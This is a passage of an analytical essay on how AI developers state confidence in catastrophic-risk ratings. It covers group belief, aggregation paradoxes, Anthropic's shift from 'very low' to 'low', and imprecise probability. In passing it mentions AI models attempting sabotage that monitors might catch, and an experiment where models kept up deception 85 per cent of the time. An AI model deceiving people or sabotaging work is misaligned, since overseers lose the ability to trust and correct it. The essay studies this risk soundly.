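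Finally, the statement may be advocacy for a decision the company already prefers. Advocacy can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. A barrister who privately doubts her client's innocence is not insincere when she argues for it, because the court knows her job and hears the other side. A developer that presents its case for deployment as a neutral assessment has no such excuse. Just after its table of risk ratings, Anthropic argues that because the risks are low, its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic was defending what it had already done, which doesn't make the ratings false but is a reason to ask whether it would have published a rating that implied it should stop.

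Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says that a Risk Report should assess the overall level of risk and give Anthropic's reasoning on whether it believes the benefits of its models justify that risk. A single statement in such a report can therefore both express a judgement about the risk and justify accepting it.

### Whose belief it could be

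Suppose a company's 40 safety researchers put the probability of a catastrophe from a new model in the next year at 1 in 50, its seven directors at 1 in 300 and its eight executives at 1 in 1,000. The board approves a statement that the risk is "very low", which everyone in the company understands to mean below 1 in 100. Does the company believe its statement?

What most members believe is a poor test of what a company believes, because most employees of a large company have no opinion on most of its official positions. By that test, the developer does not believe the statement, since 40 of the 55 people disagree with it.

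In *On Social Facts* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert proposed that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". Members must then speak and act as though the group were a single believer when they represent it. No member can cancel the commitment alone, and the others may rebuke someone who ignores it. A poetry group can settle on an interpretation in this way even if some members privately prefer another. On Gilbert's account, the imaginary company believes that the risk is very low once its people accept that the board's approval settles the company's position. A safety researcher can say without contradiction that the company believes the risk is very low and that she puts it at 1 in 50.

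This describes official positions well. Critics such as K. Brad Wray reply that it describes acceptance rather than belief, because a group can adopt a position for its usefulness, while people can't make themselves believe something just because it would be useful. The objection is serious for a safety statement, because all 55 people could privately put the risk at 1 in 50 and still be jointly committed to the position that it is "very low". An outsider who knew of the commitment could predict what the company would say but would learn nothing about the danger.

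Jennifer Lackey argues in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that an account like Gilbert's cannot make sense of group lies. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is dangerous, but agree to take the position that it is safe. If their agreement amounted to a belief, the company would be sincere when it told customers that smoking was safe, but Lackey holds that it would be lying. On her definition, a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive by doing so.

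Lackey therefore ties group belief to what individuals think. A group believes a claim if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, put together, are not substantively incoherent. The operative members are roughly those with authority over the matter. If only the executives and directors of the imaginary company have that authority, the company believes its statement. If the safety researchers have it too, only 15 of 55 operative members believe the statement, and Lackey sets no exact percentage that counts as significant. The company might then have no belief either way. Publishing the statement anyway would not be a lie, but Lackey, following Harry Frankfurt, would call it bullshit if the company did not care whether it was true.

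Her condition about reasons matters even when everyone agrees on the rating. One executive may think the risk is very low because monitors would catch any sabotage, while suspecting that the model would attempt it. Another may think the monitors are useless but that the model has no tendency to sabotage anything. Both sincerely say "very low", yet each rejects the other's reason. If the company put both reasons into its safety case as independent layers of protection, it would be presenting an argument that neither executive accepts.

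### Three reviewers and two premises

Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how a group can form a judgement from its members' judgements. Their central problem, the discursive dilemma, can arise in any safety case with more than one premise. The cyber example from Barrett and colleagues has two sub-claims, which head the first two columns below. Suppose three reviewers agree that the cyber risk is acceptable if and only if both sub-claims are true, and they vote as follows.

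| | No help to conventional attackers | No risk of novel attacks | Cyber risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each reviewer's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both sub-claims and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the company has the reviewers vote on the sub-claims and deduces the conclusion from the results, it will publish that the risk is acceptable, though two of the three reviewers think otherwise. If it has them vote directly on the conclusion, it will withhold the model while accepting every premise of the argument for releasing it.

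In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. They asked for a rule that always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgements and meets three conditions:

- it works for any consistent judgements the members might hold;
- it gives every member equal weight;
- it settles each claim using only the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

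No rule can meet all of these conditions when the claims include two premises and their conjunction. To stay consistent, a group has to give up one of the conditions, usually by letting its position on some claims follow from its position on others. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can be an agent with judgements of its own, which may differ from those of most of its members.

Safety cases lend themselves to voting on the premises. Different teams sign off different sections, and the top-level claim then follows from what they signed. The procedure has the advantage that the company can give reasons for its conclusion. But "our reviewers approved every step" does not imply that most reviewers, or even one of them, believed the conclusion. (If there had been three sub-claims and each reviewer had rejected a different one, every sub-claim would have passed by two votes to one and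 nobody would have accepted the whole.)

The difficulty remains if the company averages credences instead of counting votes. Suppose each reviewer gives a sub-claim a probability of 0.95 where the table has "yes" and 0.30 where it has "no", and treats the two sub-claims as independent. Reviewer A's probability for the conclusion is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For B and C it is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The average of the three is 0.49. But if the company first averages the probabilities for each sub-claim, it gets 0.73 for both, and multiplying these gives 0.54. Whether the conclusion comes out more likely true than false therefore depends on which step the company does first. Multiplying the averages is a mistake because the sub-claims are no longer independent once the reviewers' opinions have been averaged. In this example, a reviewer who doubts one sub-claim is confident of the other.

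A published judgement can come from a procedure that looks sound and still not match what the reviewers think. Outsiders could see how much the two differ if the company published the reviewers' individual estimates beside its own conclusion. OpenAI could start by publishing the independent risk estimates that its September guidelines require from dissenting colleagues.

### Reasons to treat the statement as a belief, and reasons not to

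If we treat the statement as a belief, we can hold the company to it by checking it for coherence, comparing it with what other developers say about the same risk, and eventually scoring it. The February report makes the coherence check possible. In it, Anthropic called four things "load-bearing" for most of the routes to catastrophe it considered: its expectations before training, its findings about the model's alignment, its findings about the model's capabilities, and its safeguards. It also said that a substantial change in any one of them could raise the risk substantially. If Anthropic meant this, bad news about one of the four should have changed its rating.

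Coherence and scoring tests work even on positions nobody believes, just as an auditor can find contradictions in a company's accounts without asking what the finance director privately thinks. But people still care whether a developer believes its stated confidence, because beliefs guide decisions. If the executives who decide on deployment privately use a different figure from the published one, checking the published figure is little help in predicting what they will do next.

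The most common argument against treating a developer's stated confidence as a belief is that the developer would call its risk low whether or not it thought so. Collman, Rogero and Brewer claim in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies have strong incentives to play down risk, because an honest estimate would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should exist. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay in a series whose essays represent only the views of their named authors.) The incentive is real, but people often sincerely believe what benefits them, so it shows that a belief is unreliable more than it shows that there isn't one. Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating in August, which is weak evidence that the rating reflects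 something besides self-interest. The evidence is weak because the increase did the company little harm. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company was not slowing development broadly.

Another argument is that lawyers, or staff thinking like lawyers, choose the words. "We currently believe" commits a company to less than "the risk is". Yet American courts have treated a corporate "we believe" as a statement that can be false. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company could still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission made the statement misleading to a reasonable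 investor. The ruling concerned documents for selling securities and doesn't govern safety reports, but the test about omitted facts is useful for them because a reader can ask what inquiry supports "we believe" without deciding whether the company believes it.

The last objection is that no single person holds the belief. A company can meet it by naming people who do. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report lists four authors and two internal reviewers. Someone can ask the four authors what they meant and whether they still think so, whereas it is unclear whom to ask about a statement issued only in the company's name.

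### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's February report rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. Sabotage by AI models and help with known chemical or biological weapons are both rated "very low but not negligible". Automated research is rated "very low", which METR (2026) would probably have disputed based on the evidence in the original report alone. Help with novel weapons is rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

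Anthropic is more specific about the harm than about its probability. One example it gives of sabotage is a model's actions raising the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by half or more. Neither its summary nor its overall assessment of sabotage gives a number for "very low". Anthropic also uses that phrase both for the risk it adds to what other developers already pose and for the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The two may differ considerably. If five developers each independently ran a risk of 1 in 1,000, the risk from all of them together would be about 1 in 200. Anthropic also summarises all four ratings by saying that risks are "low" for each threat, so in February its "low" included "very low".

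Over the following months Anthropic kept using the same phrase, although by its own account the risk went up. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Until then readers could not have known which rating Anthropic intended, or how much difference it made.

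In August Anthropic raised its official risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and in the documentation for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. But The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" a designation of "very low". In thezvi's account of the final step, the claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic, now less certain, rates it "low" out of caution.

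There are two ways to understand this step. On the first, "very low" is the risk if the arguments are sound, and "low" is Anthropic's overall credence once it allows for the chance that they are not. That would be coherent. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the arguments are sound and 1 in 1,000 if they are not. Someone who is 99 per cent sure the arguments are sound should put the overall probability at about 2 in 100,000. If she becomes only 90 per cent sure, it rises to about 11 in 100,000, more than five times as high, even though the arguments haven't changed.

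On the second reading, Anthropic still believes that the risk is very low but has published a higher rating to be safe, so the rating does not report its belief. Few people would object to a company overstating its risk, especially if it says so. But a margin of caution makes the ratings harder to compare, because a reader has to know how large the margin is and whether Anthropic added one in February. A company can also remove the margin later without having learned anything new.

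The phrase "increased uncertainty" fits the first reading and "caution" fits the second. If the first is right, Anthropic should presumably now think its February rating was somewhat too low, because incidents that reduce confidence in a way of arguing also reduce confidence in earlier conclusions that relied on it.

thezvi points out a simpler reason why the overall rating could not have stayed at "very low". Anthropic adds together several sources of misalignment risk, and one of its claims is that the risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers is "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This is a small example of a coherence check that works on words without any numbers.

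The two reports are also less directly comparable than the headlines suggested. The February rating concerned Opus 4.6, while the August one covered Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally. The description of the threat also changed. According to thezvi, the February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, which the August version excludes. The rating went up even though the threat had become narrower in that respect. It is unclear from the two ratings alone whether Anthropic became more worried about the same thing or was equally worried about more capable models.

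### What readers take the words to mean

Even people who agree on a phrase may mean different things by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work at the CIA, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean odds well below even, while Kent had meant about 65 per cent. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. They had jointly committed to the sentence, in Gilbert's sense, without sharing a belief about how likely the attack was.

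Institutions have since tried to standardise such phrases, but their definitions differ. American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines it as 0 to 10 per cent. If the probability of severe and pervasive misalignment were 15 per cent, Anthropic's claim that it is "very unlikely" would be true on the first scale and false on the second. Neither scale is much use for very small risks. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1 per cent, so it includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in ten million, which differ by a factor of 50,000.

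Words for small probabilities seem especially unreliable. Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) told heart patients taking statins how likely the drugs' side effects were, using words for some and numbers for others. Patients who were told that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect estimated its probability at 18 per cent on average. Those given the actual figure, 0.04 per cent, estimated 2.1 per cent, which was much closer but still about fifty times too high.

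Psychologists have also found that people attach a higher number to the same phrase when they already think the event is common. Someone who works on AI risk and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent may call 1 per cent "very low", while an aircraft engineer would be unlikely to describe a 1 per cent chance of a crash that way. Publishing a definition has only a limited effect. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports interpreted the terms as less extreme than the panel's definitions, and that their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the word in each sentence made interpretations more consistent.

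### The demand for numbers

Collman and colleagues want developers to go further and quantify the whole risk. They reviewed versions of five safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Their main criticism is that developers treat any risk their frameworks leave out as small enough to ignore, without arguing that it is. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it did not yet understand the risk from highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving the risk out, though a well-supported claim that it was below some percentage would.

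Collman and colleagues also show how developers present beliefs as facts. They quote developers and insert the missing words. Where Anthropic writes that a safety standard "is appropriate" for its current models, they add "we believe". Where Google DeepMind writes of models that pose severe risks, they add that DeepMind *assesses* the models to pose those risks. Without such words, the developer asserts a fact instead of reporting a belief, which is worse for the reader here because it hides the possibility that the test missed something. In its more recent Risk Reports, Anthropic largely meets this complaint by stating what it believes and rating the overall risk, but it does not provide the numbers that Collman and colleagues ask for.

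A developer that goes ahead may believe only that the risk it adds is below its break-even point, which doesn't require confidence that the total risk is low. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. A company could accept that argument, think the total risk from AI is very high, and still deploy. It is therefore convincing to accuse a developer of unwarranted confidence when it says or implies that the total risk is acceptable. The accusation is weaker against a developer that claims only that it isn't making things worse, though that developer then has to defend its prediction of what its competitors would do.

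Collman and colleagues say that a responsible company should put a number on its uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess", and then update it. They would accept wide uncertainty where understanding is poor. They cite NASA as an organisation that publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

NASA's estimates of shuttle risk support both sides of the argument over stating confidence in numbers. When Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, which is much closer to what the engineers expected. A critic of numbers can say that the managers' figure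 was false precision, since it made wishful thinking look like measurement. But the figures also revealed a thousandfold disagreement within NASA, which might have stayed hidden if engineers and managers had been asked only for words and had both written "very low".

The more general worry about false precision is that readers can't tell from a precise figure how much of it came from arbitrary choices. If a developer used Laplace's rule to arrive at "1 in 1,000", for instance, the figure would mostly reflect its choice of reference class. Managers who know that a number has to fall below a threshold also have a reason to adjust those choices until it does.

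Much of this objection is to numbers given without explanation. A developer could report that its reviewers' estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and name the assumption that caused most of the spread, without settling on a single figure. This would be about as vague as the reviewers' own views, but far more informative than "low". The objection still holds where reviewers cannot honestly give even a range. If a company requires a figure from them anyway, they will supply one, and the published number will not represent anyone's belief.

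## When ignorance is too great for a single number

A reviewer who can't justify a probability of catastrophe, or even a range, may still know a good deal about the model. She may have strong evidence that it can't cause some kinds of damage, weak evidence about others and none about the rest. In February Anthropic tried to convey such a mixture by rating AI help with novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A single number would omit the uncertainty, so a board told "1 in 1,000" couldn't tell whether the figure came from years of testing or from almost no evidence.

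### Chance and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. When you roll a die, your uncertainty about which face will come up is aleatory. If you also don't know what is on the faces, that uncertainty is epistemic. Inspecting the die would remove the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that most of the uncertainty about catastrophic AI risks comes from ignorance rather than chance. Computer break-ins are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to study. New models will also interact with economies and governments that nobody understands well. In one experiment Lohn mentions, AI models kept up a deception 85 per cent of the time. That figure measures chance within the experiment, but experts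 still don't know when a model in real use would start deceiving people, or how society would respond.

The 5 per cent doubt in the earlier example was also epistemic, because the developer's safety claim was already either true or false. That doubt accounted for nearly all of the developer's overall probability of catastrophe.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He proposes that experts report two more numbers beside a probability, and explains them with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and have to decide how sure you should be of rolling a star.

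- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. You know of one starred side in six, so it is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after you subtract the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.
- **Probability**, as Lohn estimates it, is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], for certainty of a star (*C*), certainty of no star (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). The three always add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. Belief in this sense differs from a credence, because a credence of 1/6 in a star would commit you to 5/6 in no star, whereas your Belief in no star is only 2/6.

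Experts can give the same probability for very different reasons. In a forecasting study that Lohn discusses, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.25. They could have meant [0.25, 0.75, 0] (belief, disbelief, ignorance), with no ignorance and a Plausibility of only 0.25 for extinction. Or they could have meant [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which would mean they had almost no evidence either way. Lohn's formula still gives 0.25, but the Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker would presumably want to know which they meant, since more research could change their minds far more easily in the second case.

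Lohn's formula for probability is doubtful in the second case, however, because it divides the 0.996 of ignorance in the same 1 to 3 ratio as the evidence, even though there is hardly any evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally would give a probability of 0.499 instead of 0.25. An expert who says "0.25" with so little evidence is either guessing or using a rule to fill in what she doesn't know.

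The study also had a group of sceptics, whose probability of extinction was 0.001, 250 times lower than the concerned group's. Lohn shows that the two groups could have had the same Belief in extinction. If the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would disagree only about the evidence against extinction and about how much they didn't know. Lohn thinks the real groups probably did differ over the evidence for extinction, judging by the reasons they gave, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

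He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He concedes that the answers may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice giving them. Even so, a developer that answered both questions would tell outsiders more than one that said only that the risk was "low".

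### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn's triplets are a simple case of a belief function, which the statistician Glenn Shafer developed from work by Arthur Dempster. An expert distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities. She can put weight on "a cyberattack or a biological attack" without deciding how to split it between the two. Belief in a claim is the total weight on sets that guarantee it, and plausibility is the total weight on sets compatible with it.

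Dempster's rule combines the weights of two independent experts. Multiply each weight from one expert by each weight from the other, and assign the product to whatever the two sets have in common. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" have nothing in common, so the products of those weights measure the conflict, *K*. The rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − *K*. For two triplets,

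*K* = *C*₁*N*₂ + *N*₁*C*₂

combined *C* = (*C*₁*C*₂ + *C*₁*I*₂ + *I*₁*C*₂) / (1 − *K*)

Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. If the remaining weight represents ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. There is no conflict, and the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If the remaining weight represents evidence of safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The conflict is then 0.29, and the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. The same two percentages can therefore combine to a figure well above both or well below both, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

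Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, objected that the rule can give absurd results when experts disagree sharply. *Zadeh Example*, a demonstration for a statistics package, works through his case of two doctors. One is 99 per cent sure that the patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1 per cent chance. The other is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 per cent. The doctors overlap only on the tumour, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 belongs to pairs of diagnoses that conflict. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so it makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

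The result depends on each doctor having ruled out the other's diagnosis completely. If we treat each doctor as only 90 per cent reliable, we multiply their weights by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives a sensible result, with meningitis and concussion at about 0.47 each and the tumour at about 0.01. Another remedy, Yager's rule, counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. With the doctors' original weights, it gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and puts nearly all the weight on ignorance.

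Both rules also require independent experts, which is a serious limitation for safety reviews, where several people often read the same test results. If a board applied Dempster's rule to five reviewers of one report, it would count the report five times. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging that keeps the combined figures between the individual ones.

### Sets of probabilities

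Another approach uses many ordinary probabilities at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's beliefs under this approach to a committee inside their head. Each member has a complete and consistent set of credences and updates them in the usual way. The person believes whatever all the members agree on. If the members' credences in a catastrophe run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the person's credence is that whole range.

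Keynes had noticed that equal probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence, and a range can show this difference. Suppose you have watched a coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses, and know nothing about a second coin. A single credence in heads would be 1/2 for both, although you have far more evidence about the first. If you use a set of probabilities instead, you assign 1/2 to the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 to the second.

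Ranges can also arise when every individual figure is precise. Suppose tests show that 1 attack in 100 gets past a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that 1 in 100 gets past a separate monitor. If the two safeguards fail independently, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. The rate is 1 in 100 if the same attacks get past both, and zero if no attack does. Until somebody tests the safeguards together, the evidence supports only a range from 0 to 1 in 100, and a developer that reports 1 in 10,000 has assumed that they fail independently.

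Very wide ranges have a serious defect, which philosophers call belief inertia. If the committee's credences in a claim cover everything from 0 to 1, they still will after any ordinary evidence. Evidence changes each member's credence, but another, more extreme member always ends up with the credence the first one had. Someone who starts with this kind of complete ignorance can never learn from a safety test. To learn anything, she has to exclude some extreme opinions at the start, and she needs a reason for doing so.

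New information can even widen a range, an effect known as dilation. Suppose you know nothing about whether a model is misaligned, so your range for misalignment is 0 to 1. A colleague who knows writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, hides which side is which, and tosses it. The coin shows "misaligned". Your credence in heads was 1/2, but now the coin has landed heads only if the model is misaligned, so your range for heads also becomes 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the coin had shown "not misaligned". Defenders of ranges reply that each committee member has reasoned correctly, but it is awkward for a theory of evidence if you can know beforehand that looking at the coin will leave you less sure.

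### The case for a single credence

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of credences. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 10 to 80 per cent. Elga offers you two bets, one right after the other, and tells you about both beforehand. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

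Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so it is foolish to refuse both. Nobody who has a single credence and cares only about money would refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60 per cent and Bet B at any credence above 40 per cent. But with your range, the expected result of Bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If a bet is optional whenever the committee disagrees about it, you may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

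Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45 per cent, but then the range no longer affects what you do. You could adopt a rule that you must accept Bet B if you have refused Bet A. Elga objects that the consequences of Bet B are the same whether or not anybody offered you Bet A. (He does not claim that everyone with the same evidence must have the same credence. A developer and a regulator could hold different single figures.)

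Critics have found a gap in the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged that one kind of rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets. Judging options by their worst expected result can do this if you consider the whole sequence of bets. If you judge each bet alone, you refuse both, since either could have an expected loss. Over the whole sequence, accepting both guarantees $5, and no other plan has a worst case as good. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. The argument therefore doesn't prove that ranges are irrational, but it shows that a board using one shouldn't make connected decisions in isolation.

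Bayesians object, more convincingly, that ordinary probability already expresses ignorance if you spread your credence over possible failure rates. Suppose one developer is certain that its model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 uses. Another is 99 per cent sure that its model never fails and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a failure rate of 1 in 10. Both have a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the next use will fail. But the first developer should put the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 uses at 63 per cent, and the second should put it at 1 per cent. After a single failure, the first would keep its estimate of the failure rate and the second would raise its own to 1 in 10. Much of Lohn's complaint is therefore about people reporting one number when they could report the whole distribution.

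The difficulty is choosing the distribution. As with the cube factory, treating all failure rates within some limits as equally likely gives different credences from treating all values of the average number of uses between failures as equally likely. A set of probabilities can include both distributions, but a set broad enough to include every such distribution leads to belief inertia.

A single distribution also cannot justify preferring known odds to unknown ones, as many people do. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". If they are maximising their expected winnings, the first preference implies that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse. Defenders of using sets of distributions think these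 preferences can be reasonable, while strict Bayesians consider them a mistake.

### Deploy now or delay

Suppose a board must choose between deploying a model now and delaying it for six months to add a safeguard that would remove the risk of catastrophe. Delaying loses 4 units of benefit. Deploying now loses nothing if all goes well and 10,000 units in a catastrophe. The reviewers agree that the probability of catastrophe is 9 in 10,000 if the model has a certain hidden flaw and 1 in 10,000 if it doesn't, but they can't agree on how likely the flaw is.

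Weighted by probability, the expected loss from deploying is 9 units with the flaw and 1 unit without it. The board's choice depends on its decision rule.

| Rule | Deploy now | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss, if credence in the flaw is 25% | 3 | 4 | deploy |
| Lowest expected loss, if credence in the flaw is 50% | 5 | 4 | delay |
| Best worst case | 9 | 4 | delay |
| Smallest possible regret | 5 | 3 | delay |
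| Levi's rule | best if there is no flaw | best if there is a flaw | either |

An option's regret here is the most by which it could turn out worse than the alternative. A simplified form of Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that some member of the committee considers best. This reflects the board's ignorance but leaves the board without a decision. Bradley, who defends the use of sets of probabilities and has applied them to climate policy, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

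Looking only at the worst case makes the board depend on its most pessimistic estimate, even if the evidence for it is weak. With Lohn's second triplet, the board would treat the probability of extinction as 0.997 because it lacked evidence. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin limited the problem by counting only probabilities that are sufficiently reliable, but someone then has to judge which ones qualify. The rule also doesn't always favour caution. Suppose delay would let a careless competitor take the lead, adding a chance of catastrophe somewhere between 0 and 6 in 10,000. The worst expected loss from delay rises to 10, and under this rule the board should now deploy.

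Minimising expected loss seems the better rule when the board can defend its credences, and it takes more account of ignorance than its critics suggest. Suppose the board is 25 per cent sure of the flaw, and a quick test could reveal whether it exists. The board would deploy if there was no flaw and delay if there was, which would cut its expected loss from 3 to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. The test is therefore worth up to 1.25 units. A board certain that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 3 in 10,000 would gain nothing from the test, although both boards have the same credence in catastrophe. When the board can't defend any particular credence in the flaw, the worst case is at least worth knowing before it chooses.

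Expected loss becomes harder to trust when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes this figure seriously but will not prohibit such a risk on the calculation alone, because theorists still dispute whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large consequences.

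### How small risks accumulate

A board that accepts a small risk with each deployment can end up accepting a large total risk. If each of 50 independent deployments has a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, by the formula given earlier for repeated uses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that continued AI development causes human extinction, because AI might help people avoid other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th release.

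Epistemic risks don't necessarily accumulate in this way. Suppose the 0.1 per cent is the chance that an assumption behind all 50 deployments is false, and that if it is false, the first deployment will end in catastrophe. The total risk is then still 0.1 per cent. If instead no two deployments could fail in the same circumstances, the total is 5 per cent. A developer that doesn't know how its risks are related can say only that the total lies between 0.1 and 5 per cent. It can't assume the lower figure because it uses the same safety argument each time, since an assumption that held for earlier models may be false for a more capable one.

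### A limit for a company's whole lifetime

In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed that once AI is powerful enough, a company's safety cases should perhaps have to show that the company will cause less than a 0.25 per cent existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) over its whole lifetime. Divided equally among 50 independent deployments, that total allows each one a risk of about 1 in 20,000.

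Greenblatt's figure of 0.25 per cent is his guess at the risk a company under no outside pressure could accept without delaying to reduce it further. He weighs that risk against the harm of waiting. About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year, as do about 0.2 per cent of people under 50 in developed countries, and society might collapse for other reasons during a delay. He counts both deaths and the loss of human control over the future as reasons not to go ahead, and guesses that an AI catastrophe of this kind would kill slightly under half of all people on average. He gives no formula for deriving his figure from these considerations, and says he is sympathetic to 1 per cent.

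On Greenblatt's assumptions, a 0.25 per cent risk means just under ten million expected deaths, compared with about 56 million deaths from all causes each year. That comparison supports going ahead only if advanced AI would soon prevent a good share of those 56 million deaths, which is uncertain. Greenblatt's limit is also more lenient than the one Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Over ten years, his limit would allow 2,500 times as much risk of a far worse outcome.

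A limit for one company does not account for the number of companies. Greenblatt would prefer a budget of roughly 0.25 per cent for the whole industry, forever, which companies would divide among themselves as they do with tradable pollution permits. He would use the estimates of safety researchers whom AI companies and governments regard reasonably well, because people who start from different credences will reach very different figures.

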